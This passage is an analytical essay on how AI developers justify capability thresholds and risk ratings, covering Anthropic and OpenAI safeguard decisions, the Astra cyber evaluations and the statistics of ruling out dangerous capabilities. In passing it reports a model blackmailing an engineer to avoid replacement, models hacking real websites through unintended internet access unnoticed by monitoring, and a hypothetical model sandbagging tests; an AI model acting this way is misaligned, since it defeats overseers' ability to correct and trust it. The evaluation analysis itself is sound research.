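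So "cannot rule out" becomes easier to assert as the tests get worse, which isn't necessarily a fault. If the phrase obliges a company to add expensive safeguards, the company has a financial reason to build better tests. But if a company has to add safeguards only after its tests show danger, weak tests save it money. At 18 percent, a company could truthfully say either "we have no proof that the model has reached the threshold" or "we cannot rule it out", and could choose between them according to what it wanted to do.

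The precautionary rule also has a gap. A company that wanted to avoid safeguards at 18 percent could keep the same test but lower how sure it has to be that the model falls short of the threshold. It could then announce that the model falls short, with some uncertainty. Anthropic's wording on CB-2 might represent a much smaller chance than 18 percent, but it doesn't let a reader tell.

Anthropic's current policy puts the burden of proof on the company, at least on paper. Samadi notes that Anthropic admits it can't say in detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and instead requires itself to make a strong case for safety. This lets it use evidence that nobody anticipated. But Anthropic also decides whether its own case is strong enough, which weakens the burden of proof. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that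 the system depends mainly on trust, because of this flexibility and because the company can rewrite the policy.

### Models treated as if they had crossed

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter safeguards intended to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It was the company's first model to trigger them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that evaluators found the model may be able to help novices make bioweapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described someone trying to synthesise a virus like COVID and said the company's modelling suggested "this might be possible".

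The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that Opus 4 raised participants' success rate 2.5-fold in a test of planning bioweapons-related tasks, just below the ASL-3 threshold. On that result alone, Anthropic could have announced that the model hadn't reached the threshold, but it applied the safeguards anyway. A precautionary rule is meant for such cases, because a small change in the participants or the grading might have moved the result across the threshold. The ratio also doesn't show how capable the participants became, since a rise from 2 to 5 percent and a rise from 30 to 75 percent are both 2.5-fold.

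Anthropic was more definite about the next level up, announcing that it had "ruled out" that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 safeguards. Obsolete objected that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, including detailed tests for warning signs, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic answered that a later revision had replaced this approach and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. But those thresholds were fairly general, and the policy did not include the promised tests. From those tests, outsiders could have learned which results would have prevented Anthropic from ruling out ASL-4, which they need to know to judge any claim of this kind.

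OpenAI took a similar precaution on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code for its users. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI said it was taking a "precautionary approach" and would treat the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI was saying both that it had not proved the capability and that it would act as if it had. New evidence that the model was harmless would have made the safeguards unnecessary, but it would not have made either statement false.

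In February 2026, OpenAI did the same in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it "treated as High" in that area. In an August post, OpenAI instead described earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as "assessed at" the High threshold. Its evidence may well have improved by then, since Sol was a newer model. But a reader who saw only the later wording could easily assume that OpenAI had established the capability from the start.

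Treating a model as if it has crossed a risk threshold lets a company act before it is certain, which matters when certainty might take months or require a disaster. The burden falls mostly on legitimate users, such as biologists whose questions the filters block. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer may also have less reason to find out whether the model needed them, and the public may never learn whether the precaution was right.

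### The Astra case

OpenAI's verdict on Astra's cyber capabilities went from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in 25 days. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was at the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments. The post contained no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test it.

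On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it now believed "Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". Two days later it released the model and published the system card, which gives a fuller account of the tests.

A model can qualify as Critical in two ways. It can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given a general goal. We call these the exploit condition and the attack condition.

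The announcement reported that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. The benchmark consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full credit. But OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that Astra had learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published flaw, and got credit for exploiting that one instead.

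OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of its skill. This result still falls short of the exploit condition, which requires the model to find new flaws, because the evaluators supplied flaws that people had already found. Astra also happened to discover and use two zero-days while working on its tasks, and this is the best evidence from the test.

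The expert assessments, on a browser and an operating system, come closest to the exploit condition. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. Read literally, the request to adapt the browser attack is human intervention, but it corrected a mistake in the test and gave Astra no help in solving it.

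Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive cyber capabilities, covered far more targets than OpenAI's two. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

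OpenAI's and Irregular's findings may be compatible. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 sub-agents (additional instances of the model working on parts of a task), and the two testers may have meant different things by "hardened". But the exploit condition requires targets that are both hardened and numerous, and the published evidence supports each requirement only separately. OpenAI's tests used only two hardened targets, while Irregular's covered many targets, but the attacks on the fully hardened ones failed.

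There is less evidence for the attack condition. Irregular also ran ten long offensive exercises, and Astra completed nine of them at least once. Its average success rate was 59 percent, 32 percentage points higher than Sol's. These exercises test whether a model can complete an operation with many steps, which is much of what the condition describes. OpenAI does not say in its summary whether the targets were hardened or whether Astra's strategies were novel. The browser and operating system tests began from a stated goal, but the goal was to break one program, which involves less strategy than attacking an organisation.

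OpenAI didn't specify which condition it relied on. It described the verdict as meaning that Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems. This closely follows the exploit condition, which is also the one most of the evidence supports. As Samadi notes, the framework allows a judgement based on all the evidence, so OpenAI did not need a passing score on any one test. The case for "meets" is good on Astra's ability to find and exploit new flaws by itself, but weaker on its ability to do so across many well-protected systems.

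OpenAI attributed the change of verdict to more evidence and additional evaluations. Astra may have improved somewhat during August, since OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work, but most of the ability OpenAI confirmed in September was probably there on 7 August. If OpenAI had waited for "meets" before acting, work on Astra would have continued for more than three weeks without the stricter controls. This is the best practical argument for giving "cannot rule out" its own consequences.

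### What "very low" and "low" could mean

All the verdicts above concern a capability threshold. Anthropic also publishes ratings of overall risk, including the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, where a model acts harmfully without anyone asking it to. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated this risk as "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models Anthropic had deployed as of that summer. In April 2026, Anthropic rated the risk for Claude Mythos Preview as very low "but higher than for previous models", and on 14 August it raised the rating to "low".

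Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents for its higher risk rating. Anthropic's September system card attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after these disclosures. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's report makes several claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Anthropic concludes that these claims together support "very low", but settles on "low" out of caution. Mowshowitz agreed with the higher rating and doubted several of the claims. Anthropic also argued that its monitoring would probably catch a seriously misaligned model. But models in one of its evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three of those cases, and Anthropic noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look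 back.

Describing the higher rating as extra caution somewhat understates what such incidents do to an estimate. Suppose that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if Anthropic's argument is sound and 1 in 100 if the argument has a serious flaw. If Anthropic sees a 1 percent chance of a flaw, the overall chance is

0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1/100 ≈ 1 in 5,000.

If the incidents raise the chance of a flaw in the argument to 10 percent, the overall chance rises more than fivefold, to about 1 in 900, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. This would happen even if Anthropic changed none of its claims. The greater uncertainty is itself a higher risk, so the rating can rise without an added margin for caution.

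Anthropic rates risk in words, so the numbers in the following example are invented. Its report defines misalignment risk as expected catastrophic harm. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 means 100 expected deaths a year, and a chance of 1 in 100 means 10,000. Many people would call a 1 in 100 chance of rain very low, but British nuclear regulators set the limit for a member of the public at a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000. Someone could call any of these figures "low" without misusing the word.

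On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected the executive summary of the Claude Mythos 5 system card, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. A reader of the summary could hardly have spotted the error, since neither word came with a number. Seven weeks later, a change from "very low" to "low" made headlines.

The same word can also express different degrees of confidence. In August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research and development as "low" too, but rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found noticeably less conviction behind that rating, because models had saturated the company's best tests. In February, Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this conclusion rested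 mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. If those employees misjudged what the model could do, the risk rating was wrong too.

A rating can also turn out to have been wrong at the time. In August, Anthropic revised its own February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that some of its biological filters had been off for eleven months. They were already off in February, but Anthropic didn't know. A catastrophe would not strictly refute a rating of "low", since unlikely things sometimes happen, nor would a quiet year confirm it. But outsiders can check the facts behind the rating, such as whether the filters were on. They can also agree with the rating while disputing the reasons for it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report but affirmed that the risk is low. Because neither METR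 nor Anthropic gave a number, their estimates could still differ by a factor of a hundred.

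## From a test result to a capability

A test gives a model a score, but a capability claim is about what the model can do outside the test. Language examiners make the same inference when they use an exam score to predict how well someone will cope at work. The website languagetesting.info compares this to a doctor diagnosing a condition from its symptoms, and points out that any such inference can go wrong. AI models also raise an earlier problem, because it isn't obvious what it means for a model to be "able" to do something.

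### What it means to have a capability

The simplest way to infer a capability from a test result is to assume that a model can do whatever it has done, which works if the task can't be completed by luck. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, treat a completed task as conclusive proof that the model can do at least that much. The condition about luck is needed because a program that prints random characters would eventually print a working computer virus, and it would be odd to say that the program can write viruses.

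*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026), a paper on how models come to reason, accounts for luck by treating capability as the probability that a model solves a given task. If this probability is practically zero, the task is out of the model's reach, and if it is above a chosen bound, the model has the capability. The model solves tasks in between only some of the time.

Where to set the bound on the success rate depends on how much an attacker loses with each failure. A model that breaks into a server once in every hundred attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts, which an attacker may be able to run overnight. The same success rate would be of little use to someone growing a virus in a laboratory, where each failure wastes weeks.

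A success rate also doesn't distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that refuses to. The conditional analysis is a standard way for philosophers to separate the two in people. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) version, someone has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Philosophers have since adapted this to AI models, so that a model is able to do a task if there are some conditions (a prompt, a set of tools, a way of sampling its answers) under which it reliably succeeds when it tries.

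Here, a model is "trying" to do a task if the best explanation of its output is that it was an attempt at that task, whether or not the model wants anything. Evaluators can check whether a model is trying by changing the input. If the task is to find the flaw in a program, the answer should change when they move the flaw but not when they only rename the variables. A model that always answers "line 40" would fail the first check, even if the flaw was originally there.

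If a model never passes without trying, then

pass rate = (share of questions it tries) × (success rate when it tries).

Suppose that a model refuses 95 of 100 questions about hacking and answers the other 5 correctly. Its pass rate is 5 percent, but its success rate per attempt is 100 percent. With a different prompt, it attempts 80 questions and gets 60 right, so its pass rate is 60 percent and its success rate per attempt is 75 percent. The second result is much better evidence of ability, because five successes out of five are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true success rate as low as 55 percent. Training a model to refuse mostly reduces the share of questions it attempts without changing its success rate per attempt, so a developer can make a model much safer to offer to the public without making it less capable.

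The conditional analysis has well-known counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so the simple version implies that she lacked the ability, which seems wrong. Requiring reliable success over many attempts mostly solves this. The philosopher Keith Lehrer gave a harder case, in which someone has a pathological aversion to red sweets because they remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, so he satisfies the analysis, but he seems unable to take one because he is incapable of choosing to.

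The equivalent for AI would be a model trained so thoroughly for safety that no prompt could make it attempt a dangerous task. It might still succeed if it tried. For a safety claim, it is probably best to say that this model has the capability for as long as someone could undo the training, for instance by stealing the model and training it further. The encyclopedia describes a crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam packaging, which is still fragile although it wouldn't break if struck. Similarly, a model behind a perfect output filter keeps its capability, even though the product as a whole lacks it.

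If a capability is defined as something a model can do under some conditions, a failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one, because another prompt or tool might have worked. The definition also doesn't cover what a person can do with the model's help, which is what many thresholds are about.

### Whether the test resembles the use

In a 1993 article on testing, the sociologist Trevor Pinch argued that every test depends on a judgement of similarity. People test a bridge, a drug or an engine in one situation and project the result onto another, which requires accepting that the two situations are alike in the ways that matter. The test itself can't show that they are. Any two situations are alike in some respects and different in others, so a critic who dislikes a result can accept the measurements and still deny that they apply to the new situation.

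*Inventing Accuracy*, sociologist Donald MacKenzie's 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance, examines a dispute of this kind. The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them west from California to an atoll in the Marshall Islands. In a war they would have flown north over the Arctic to the Soviet Union. Critics asked whether accuracy on the test route showed anything about accuracy on the wartime route, since gravity varies slightly from place to place and no missile had ever flown the wartime route.

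The usual measure of accuracy is the radius of the circle around the target in which half of the warheads land. Suppose that this radius is 200 metres in tests, and that the misses scatter in a bell-shaped pattern. If a gravity error on the northern route shifted every warhead 300 metres in the same direction, the scatter would be as tight as before, but only about one warhead in six would land within 200 metres of its target. More test flights across the Pacific would not reveal the error.

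Defenders of the missiles answered that satellites had mapped the Earth's gravity and that the guidance software corrected for it. The answer was reasonable, but it moved the argument from the flights to the maps and software, which critics could also question. The people involved also had interests in the outcome. Some doubters preferred bombers, and others opposed any plan for a first strike, which would have needed very accurate missiles. MacKenzie asked whether beneath such disputes there are technical facts, insulated from politics and organisational interests, that no rational person could dispute. Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, calls this a profound question about whether people can rely on technical facts at all.

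MacKenzie also described a pattern of certainty that he called the certainty trough. The people who made the guidance systems knew the weak points of their own measurements and were fairly uncertain, as were outsiders who distrusted the whole programme. People who were loyal to the programme and used its figures without having produced them were the most certain. Readers of a system card who trust the developer but had no part in the tests are in the same position. *Donald MacKenzie’s Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars*, from 4S, an association of scholars who study science and technology, suggests that his account of accuracy and military testing may apply to AI.

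Every test differs from the real situation in some way, so a difference alone doesn't make a test worthless. A stronger objection explains how the difference could change the result, as the missile critics did when they described how one could push a warhead off course. The same standard is fair for AI evaluations. Saying only that a simulated network was not a real one is a weak objection. It is better to object that the simulated network had no defenders who could lock the intruder out, because that gives a reason to expect a lower success rate in the real world.

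*The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, a Federation of American Scientists article on missile defence, argues that even slight changes in conditions can produce new errors in complex software, so developers can make it reliable only by using it in operation and correcting the errors that emerge. This suggests that an AI system will sometimes do worse in a real attack than in a test. But it could also do better. Barnett and Thiergart point out that real settings may offer routes to success that the evaluators' narrower task ruled out.

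### Necessary and sufficient proxies

Evaluators who use a proxy task can ask whether it is necessary or sufficient for the dangerous task, which is more exact than asking how similar the two tasks are. A proxy is necessary if anyone who can do the dangerous task can also do the proxy, so failing it is evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability. A proxy is sufficient if anyone who can do it can also do the dangerous task, so passing it is evidence that a model has the capability.

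| The proxy is | If the model passes | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary only | The question stays open | It probably lacks the capability |
| Sufficient only | It probably has the capability | The question stays open |
| Both | It probably has the capability | It probably lacks the capability |
| Neither | The question stays open | The question stays open |

A claim that rules out a capability needs a necessary proxy, meaning a test that any model with the capability would pass. A claim that a model has reached a threshold needs a proxy that is at least close to sufficient, where a sufficient proxy is one that only models with the capability would pass. If a report doesn't specify which kind of proxy it used, readers can't tell what the score supports.

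Passing a test may not be necessary for having the capability it is meant to measure, as an invented example shows. Evaluators want to know whether a model can break into company networks, so they ask it to find and exploit unknown flaws in 50 programs. It fails every time, and they conclude that it can't break in, which assumes that exploiting unknown flaws is the only way into a network. But at 30 out of 100 companies, an employee has reused a password that criminals have already published, and the model can log in with it.

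In the same setting, a high score may not be sufficient to show the capability. Suppose another model solves 45 of 50 exercises, and in each one the evaluators direct it to the program that contains the flaw. On a real network, perhaps 3 of 2,000 programs have a usable flaw, and the model isn't told which. If it wrongly reports a flaw in 5 percent of the sound programs, it will make about 100 false reports while finding 2 or 3 real flaws. Each time it acts on a false report, the defenders have another chance to notice the intrusion. The model could therefore score 90 percent on the exercises and still fail at most real break-ins.

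Written tests of dangerous knowledge raise the same doubt about sufficiency, since some of what experts know may never have been written down. MacKenzie and a co-author (1995), drawing on interviews with people from the American and British nuclear weapons laboratories, set out a view of scientific knowledge as local, private and specific to particular people. On this view, scientists do more than follow set rules, and a full set of documents might not let a newcomer repeat their work. For example, British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war, but Britain still took almost six years from its 1947 decision to build a bomb to its first test in 1952, about twice as long as the Manhattan Project. Britain also had much less money and industry available, so missing know-how can explain only part of the delay. Still, the case gives reason to doubt that a model with expert scores on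 a written exam could turn a novice into a weapons maker.

Developers also rely on necessity when they use easier tasks as an early warning. They look for precursor capabilities, which they expect a model to acquire before the dangerous one, and treat further development as safe while these are absent. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability may be too small for the warning to come in time, as it may be between the Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines. Or the two capabilities may arrive together because a third factor, such as a better training method, produced both.

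Barnett and Thiergart call the assumptions behind this approach unjustifiable. That seems too strong when the precursor is a step of the dangerous task, since a model that can't read computer code is very unlikely to find flaws in it. The criticism is fairer when the precursor is just something earlier models happened to learn first. The warning then depends on later models learning things in the same order, although their developers may have trained them quite differently.

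### Answers the model has already seen

Contamination can happen because developers take much of their training data from the internet, where people also publish test questions and answers. A model may then repeat an answer it couldn't have worked out. Suppose a model can solve 40 percent of a certain kind of question, but it has memorised leaked answers to 30 of the 100 questions on the test. It gets those 30 right, plus 40 percent of the other 70, and scores 58 instead of 40.

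A look-up table that contained only the questions on a test of bioweapons knowledge and their correct answers would get a perfect score, but it couldn't answer any other question. Conversely, a model could recognise the test questions and send them to a weak component that gets them wrong, even though the rest of the model could answer them all. Nobody could tell from the scores alone whether they came from the table or an expert, or from this model or one that couldn't answer the questions.

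Real models are not look-up tables like the one in the thought experiment, but evaluators need a reason to believe this that doesn't come from the score. To check for a look-up table, they can write new questions after the model's training data ends, as OpenAI did when it suspected contamination in one of Astra's tests. They can also give the model the first half of an old question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. Researchers who tested GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on a standard set of cause-and-effect problems found that it had memorised most of the set. New questions help much less with the second model, which might recognise them as a test too.

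When some of a test's answers are in a model's training data, the model's score can be too high, which can lead to a false claim that the model has a capability. This contamination is less of a problem for a claim that the model lacks the capability, because a model that fails even after training on some of the answers would probably have done no better without them.

A developer can also spoil a test by using it too often. The system card for Anthropic's Claude 4, released in 2025, described running the same evaluations on many snapshots during training and using the results to guide the training. A critic objected that a developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes will always end up with one that passes. The model might have learned to behave well only in situations like the tested ones, or the developer might have picked a lucky snapshot.

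A model snapshot can pass a test by luck alone. Suppose that every snapshot misbehaves in 20 percent of situations and that the test consists of 10 situations. One snapshot has about an 11 percent chance of behaving well in all 10. If the developer tests 20 snapshots and their results are independent, there is about a 90 percent chance that at least one passes. The developer releases that snapshot, and it still misbehaves in 20 percent of new situations.

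Anthropic staff who worked on the assessment replied that this described their work poorly. They said they had not adjusted the model very hard against these tests, their testers had changed methods as they went, and they had given less weight to tests that had already influenced training. One of them conceded that the same problem would return if the company kept adjusting a model until its best testers could find nothing wrong. Anthropic had not reserved any test for the end, which would have been the most direct protection. That protection works only once, because a developer who fixes a model after it fails the final test is then using that test for training too.

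The critic's argument about misbehaviour also applies to dangerous capabilities. If a developer uses training to remove a model's knowledge of a subject, then tests it with the same questions that guided the training, a low score may show only that the model can no longer answer those questions.

### Construct validity

Some properties can be measured directly, such as how often a model adds two numbers correctly. Others, such as intelligence or skill at hacking, are abstract, and a test can only provide indirect evidence of them. Researchers call such an abstract property a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. A test can lack construct validity if a model can score well by using shortcuts. For example, the language model BERT scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely through shortcuts such as checking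 whether the two sentences shared many words. When researchers wrote examples in which the shortcuts led to the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell.

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), treats validity as a property of a claim and a test together, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and bad evidence for another. Its main example is GPQA, a test of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which experts with PhDs score only 65 percent. According to the brief, a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences. The claim that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences needs more evidence, such as tests in medicine and engineering with open-ended answers. A high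 score gives little support to the claim that the model has general reasoning ability, although some developers have drawn such conclusions from it.

The brief also recommends asking whether a test covers all the relevant cases, whether its results agree with an established measure, whether they hold in other settings, and what happens when people act on them. Agreement with an established measure is especially hard to show for dangerous capabilities. The designer of a new maths test can compare its scores with university exam results, but nobody has a trusted record of who can make a biological weapon.

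Similar criticisms have come from many fields. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks*, reviewed about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024 for the European Commission's research centre and grouped the studies' criticisms into nine issues. The problems they discuss include construct validity, contamination, poor documentation and developers gaming the results. One study they cite found that more than 70 percent of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains, so many tests were being used for purposes their makers had not planned. More than half of the 110 studies appeared in 2023 or later. The review collected critical papers by following citations, so it shows the range of flaws but not what share of benchmarks have them.

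The reviewers also mention an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. A score like that shows what a model can do with a very large budget, so it could be good evidence about a threat from a government but poor evidence about one from a lone criminal.

Many tests also leave out the people who use the model. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, report that by December 2023 fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10 percent considered the wider context. These figures cover all kinds of evaluation, and the researchers found a lack of trials that compare people with and without a model's help. When a threshold is about helping novices, testing the model alone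 measures only part of the construct.

Other industries improve their tests by comparing the results with what happens later. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of Covid vaccines. Reports to an American incident database helped reveal heart inflammation in some recipients, and officials then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. AI evaluators could similarly compare their results with cyberattacks, which are frequent. But there are hardly any biological weapons incidents to compare with, and the evaluations are meant to help prevent them.

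### When every model passes

A test is saturated when models score too high for it to separate them, and this can happen quickly. Weidinger and colleagues describe a field in which researchers quickly produce new fixed benchmarks and expect each to become much less useful or obsolete within a few months.

Saturation weakens rule-out claims the most, because they depend on models failing a test that every new model now passes. If passing the test is close to sufficient for having the dangerous capability, the passes are evidence that the models have it. But most proxies chosen for rule-out claims test something that is only necessary for the capability, so the passes leave the question open. A developer with no other evidence can then say only that it cannot rule the capability out.

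A perfect score can also hide large differences between models. If a model gets all 50 tasks in a test right, its true success rate could be anywhere from 94 to 100 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Suppose an attack requires 100 such steps in a row, with no second chances. Two models with the same perfect score could have true success rates of 94 percent and 99.9 percent per step. The first would complete the attack well under 1 percent of the time, and the second about 9 times out of 10.

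A test can be too hard to support a rule-out claim, which limits how far evaluators can raise the difficulty once models pass an easier one. Suppose that a dangerous task would take a skilled person 60 hours, and that every model now passes a test made of similar 10-hour tasks. The evaluators replace it with 200-hour tasks, and the newest model fails them all. Those failures are very weak evidence about the 60-hour task, because a model could be capable of 60 hours of such work without being able to pass the new test. The evaluators need a test with tasks of around 50 hours, just below the dangerous task, so that failure would still count against the capability. Once models pass that test as well, a harder one can't restore the rule-out claim.

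## What it takes to claim that a capability is absent

A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards usually has to make a rule-out claim, that test results show the model is below a threshold. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about tests his team had built at Anthropic, called this "a really hard claim to support". A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a success, because another prompt or tool might have worked. More failures strengthen the evidence, and evaluators can use statistics to calculate by how much, but the calculation relies on assumptions about the model and the test that no number of failures can confirm.

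### What a run of failures can exclude

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result, evaluators usually look for the p at which such a run would happen 5 percent of the time:

95% upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

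If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its success rate is 5.8 percent. A model with that success rate would still fail 50 times in a row in one test out of 20. Excluding a success rate of 1 percent at the same confidence level takes 299 consecutive failures, and excluding 0.1 percent takes 2,995.

Whether a 1 percent success rate is low enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If evaluators have seen n failures and an attacker gets m attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(m/n).

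| Failures in the test, with no success | Upper bound for one attempt | Upper bound for an attacker with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,841 | 0.05% | 5% |

To keep the attacker's chance of success at 5 percent, evaluators need about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker gets. They might manage that with short programming tasks, but not with a laboratory study in which each trial takes a person several weeks.

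A shorter run can still be good evidence if the success rate in question is high enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same mathematics to tests that count harmful answers, such as AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers on all 520, the result favours a harmful-answer rate of 0.5 percent over 1 percent by about 14 to 1, but favours 0.05 percent over 0.1 percent by only 1.3 to 1. A model with a true rate of 0.1 percent would get this clean result 59 percent of the time. Kaur wants developers to publish the upper bound on the rate, here 0.57 percent, which they can calculate from numbers they already have, instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful outputs.

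### Three hundred tasks that count as fifty

The formula requires independent trials, and evaluators can easily count too many. If an expert tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, Kaur counts this as one trial. A second trial would require starting from scratch, preferably with a different expert.

For its report on Claude 2, a 2023 model, Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 answers in all. Four of the prompts, roughly 1 percent, drew an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. A claim about deployment needs the rate per answer rather than per prompt, because users receive answers, and Kaur points out that readers can't work it out.

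Tasks can also resemble each other. Evaluators often write a few templates and make many variations of each, and a model that fails one variation will probably fail the others. The usual correction divides the number of tasks by the design effect:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of tasks per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Suppose evaluators make 10 variations of each of 30 templates, and the model fails all 300 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the upper bound is 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tasks are worth about 55 and the bound is 5.3 percent. With a perfect correlation they are worth 30, and the bound is 9.5 percent. Kaur warns that putting the effective number into the formula gives only an approximation.

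The correlation between tasks is also hard to estimate when a model has failed all of them, because the results don't vary. For ordinary scores, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups of related tasks to see how much the average moves. If every score is zero, the average is zero in every resample. Evaluators would have to estimate the correlation from partial scores or from a stronger model that passes some of the tasks.

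A large sample can also miss a condition that is rare in the test but common in use. Suppose a model does much better when it has a certain tool manual, and one test prompt in 10,000 includes the manual. Evaluators who run 1,000 prompts have a 90 percent chance of never seeing the effect. Srivastava (2026) proved in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that in such cases nobody can reliably estimate the risk in deployment from the model's outputs on the test. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski examined in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* when tests in a few environments can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. The number of tests required depends on how much the environments differ.

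### A formal test for absence

Most statistical tests assume that there is no effect and reject that assumption only if the data are strong enough. This is a poor way to rule out a danger, because a small or careless study will usually fail to reject the assumption. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reverse it. Their test assumes that the model's success rate is at least p₀, a safety threshold. Evaluators may conclude that the rate is below p₀ only if they see so few successes that this assumption becomes implausible.

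With a threshold of 1 percent and a 5 percent chance of error, evaluators could run 299 trials and require no successes, or run 473 trials and allow one. The longer test has more power, meaning it is more likely to reach the right conclusion when the capability is below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent would pass the short test 74 percent of the time and the long one 92 percent of the time.

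Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a sequential version, in which evaluators update after every trial and stop once the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the evaluators want to distinguish a success rate of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent. Each failure shifts the odds towards the lower rate by just under 1 percent, and each success shifts them towards the higher rate by a factor of ten. If the evaluators stop when the results favour the lower rate by 18 to 1, they can finish after 320 straight failures, but a single success would add about 255 trials. According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, the sequential method needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

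They then applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported a capability as absent were underpowered for the policy claims that accompanied them. The abstract does not name these evaluations. If a hypothetical policy requires a success rate below 1 percent and the evaluators run 50 trials, a model with a success rate of exactly 1 percent would fail all 50 about 60 percent of the time. Fifty failures would therefore be weak evidence that the rate is below 1 percent, although the model may well lack the capability.

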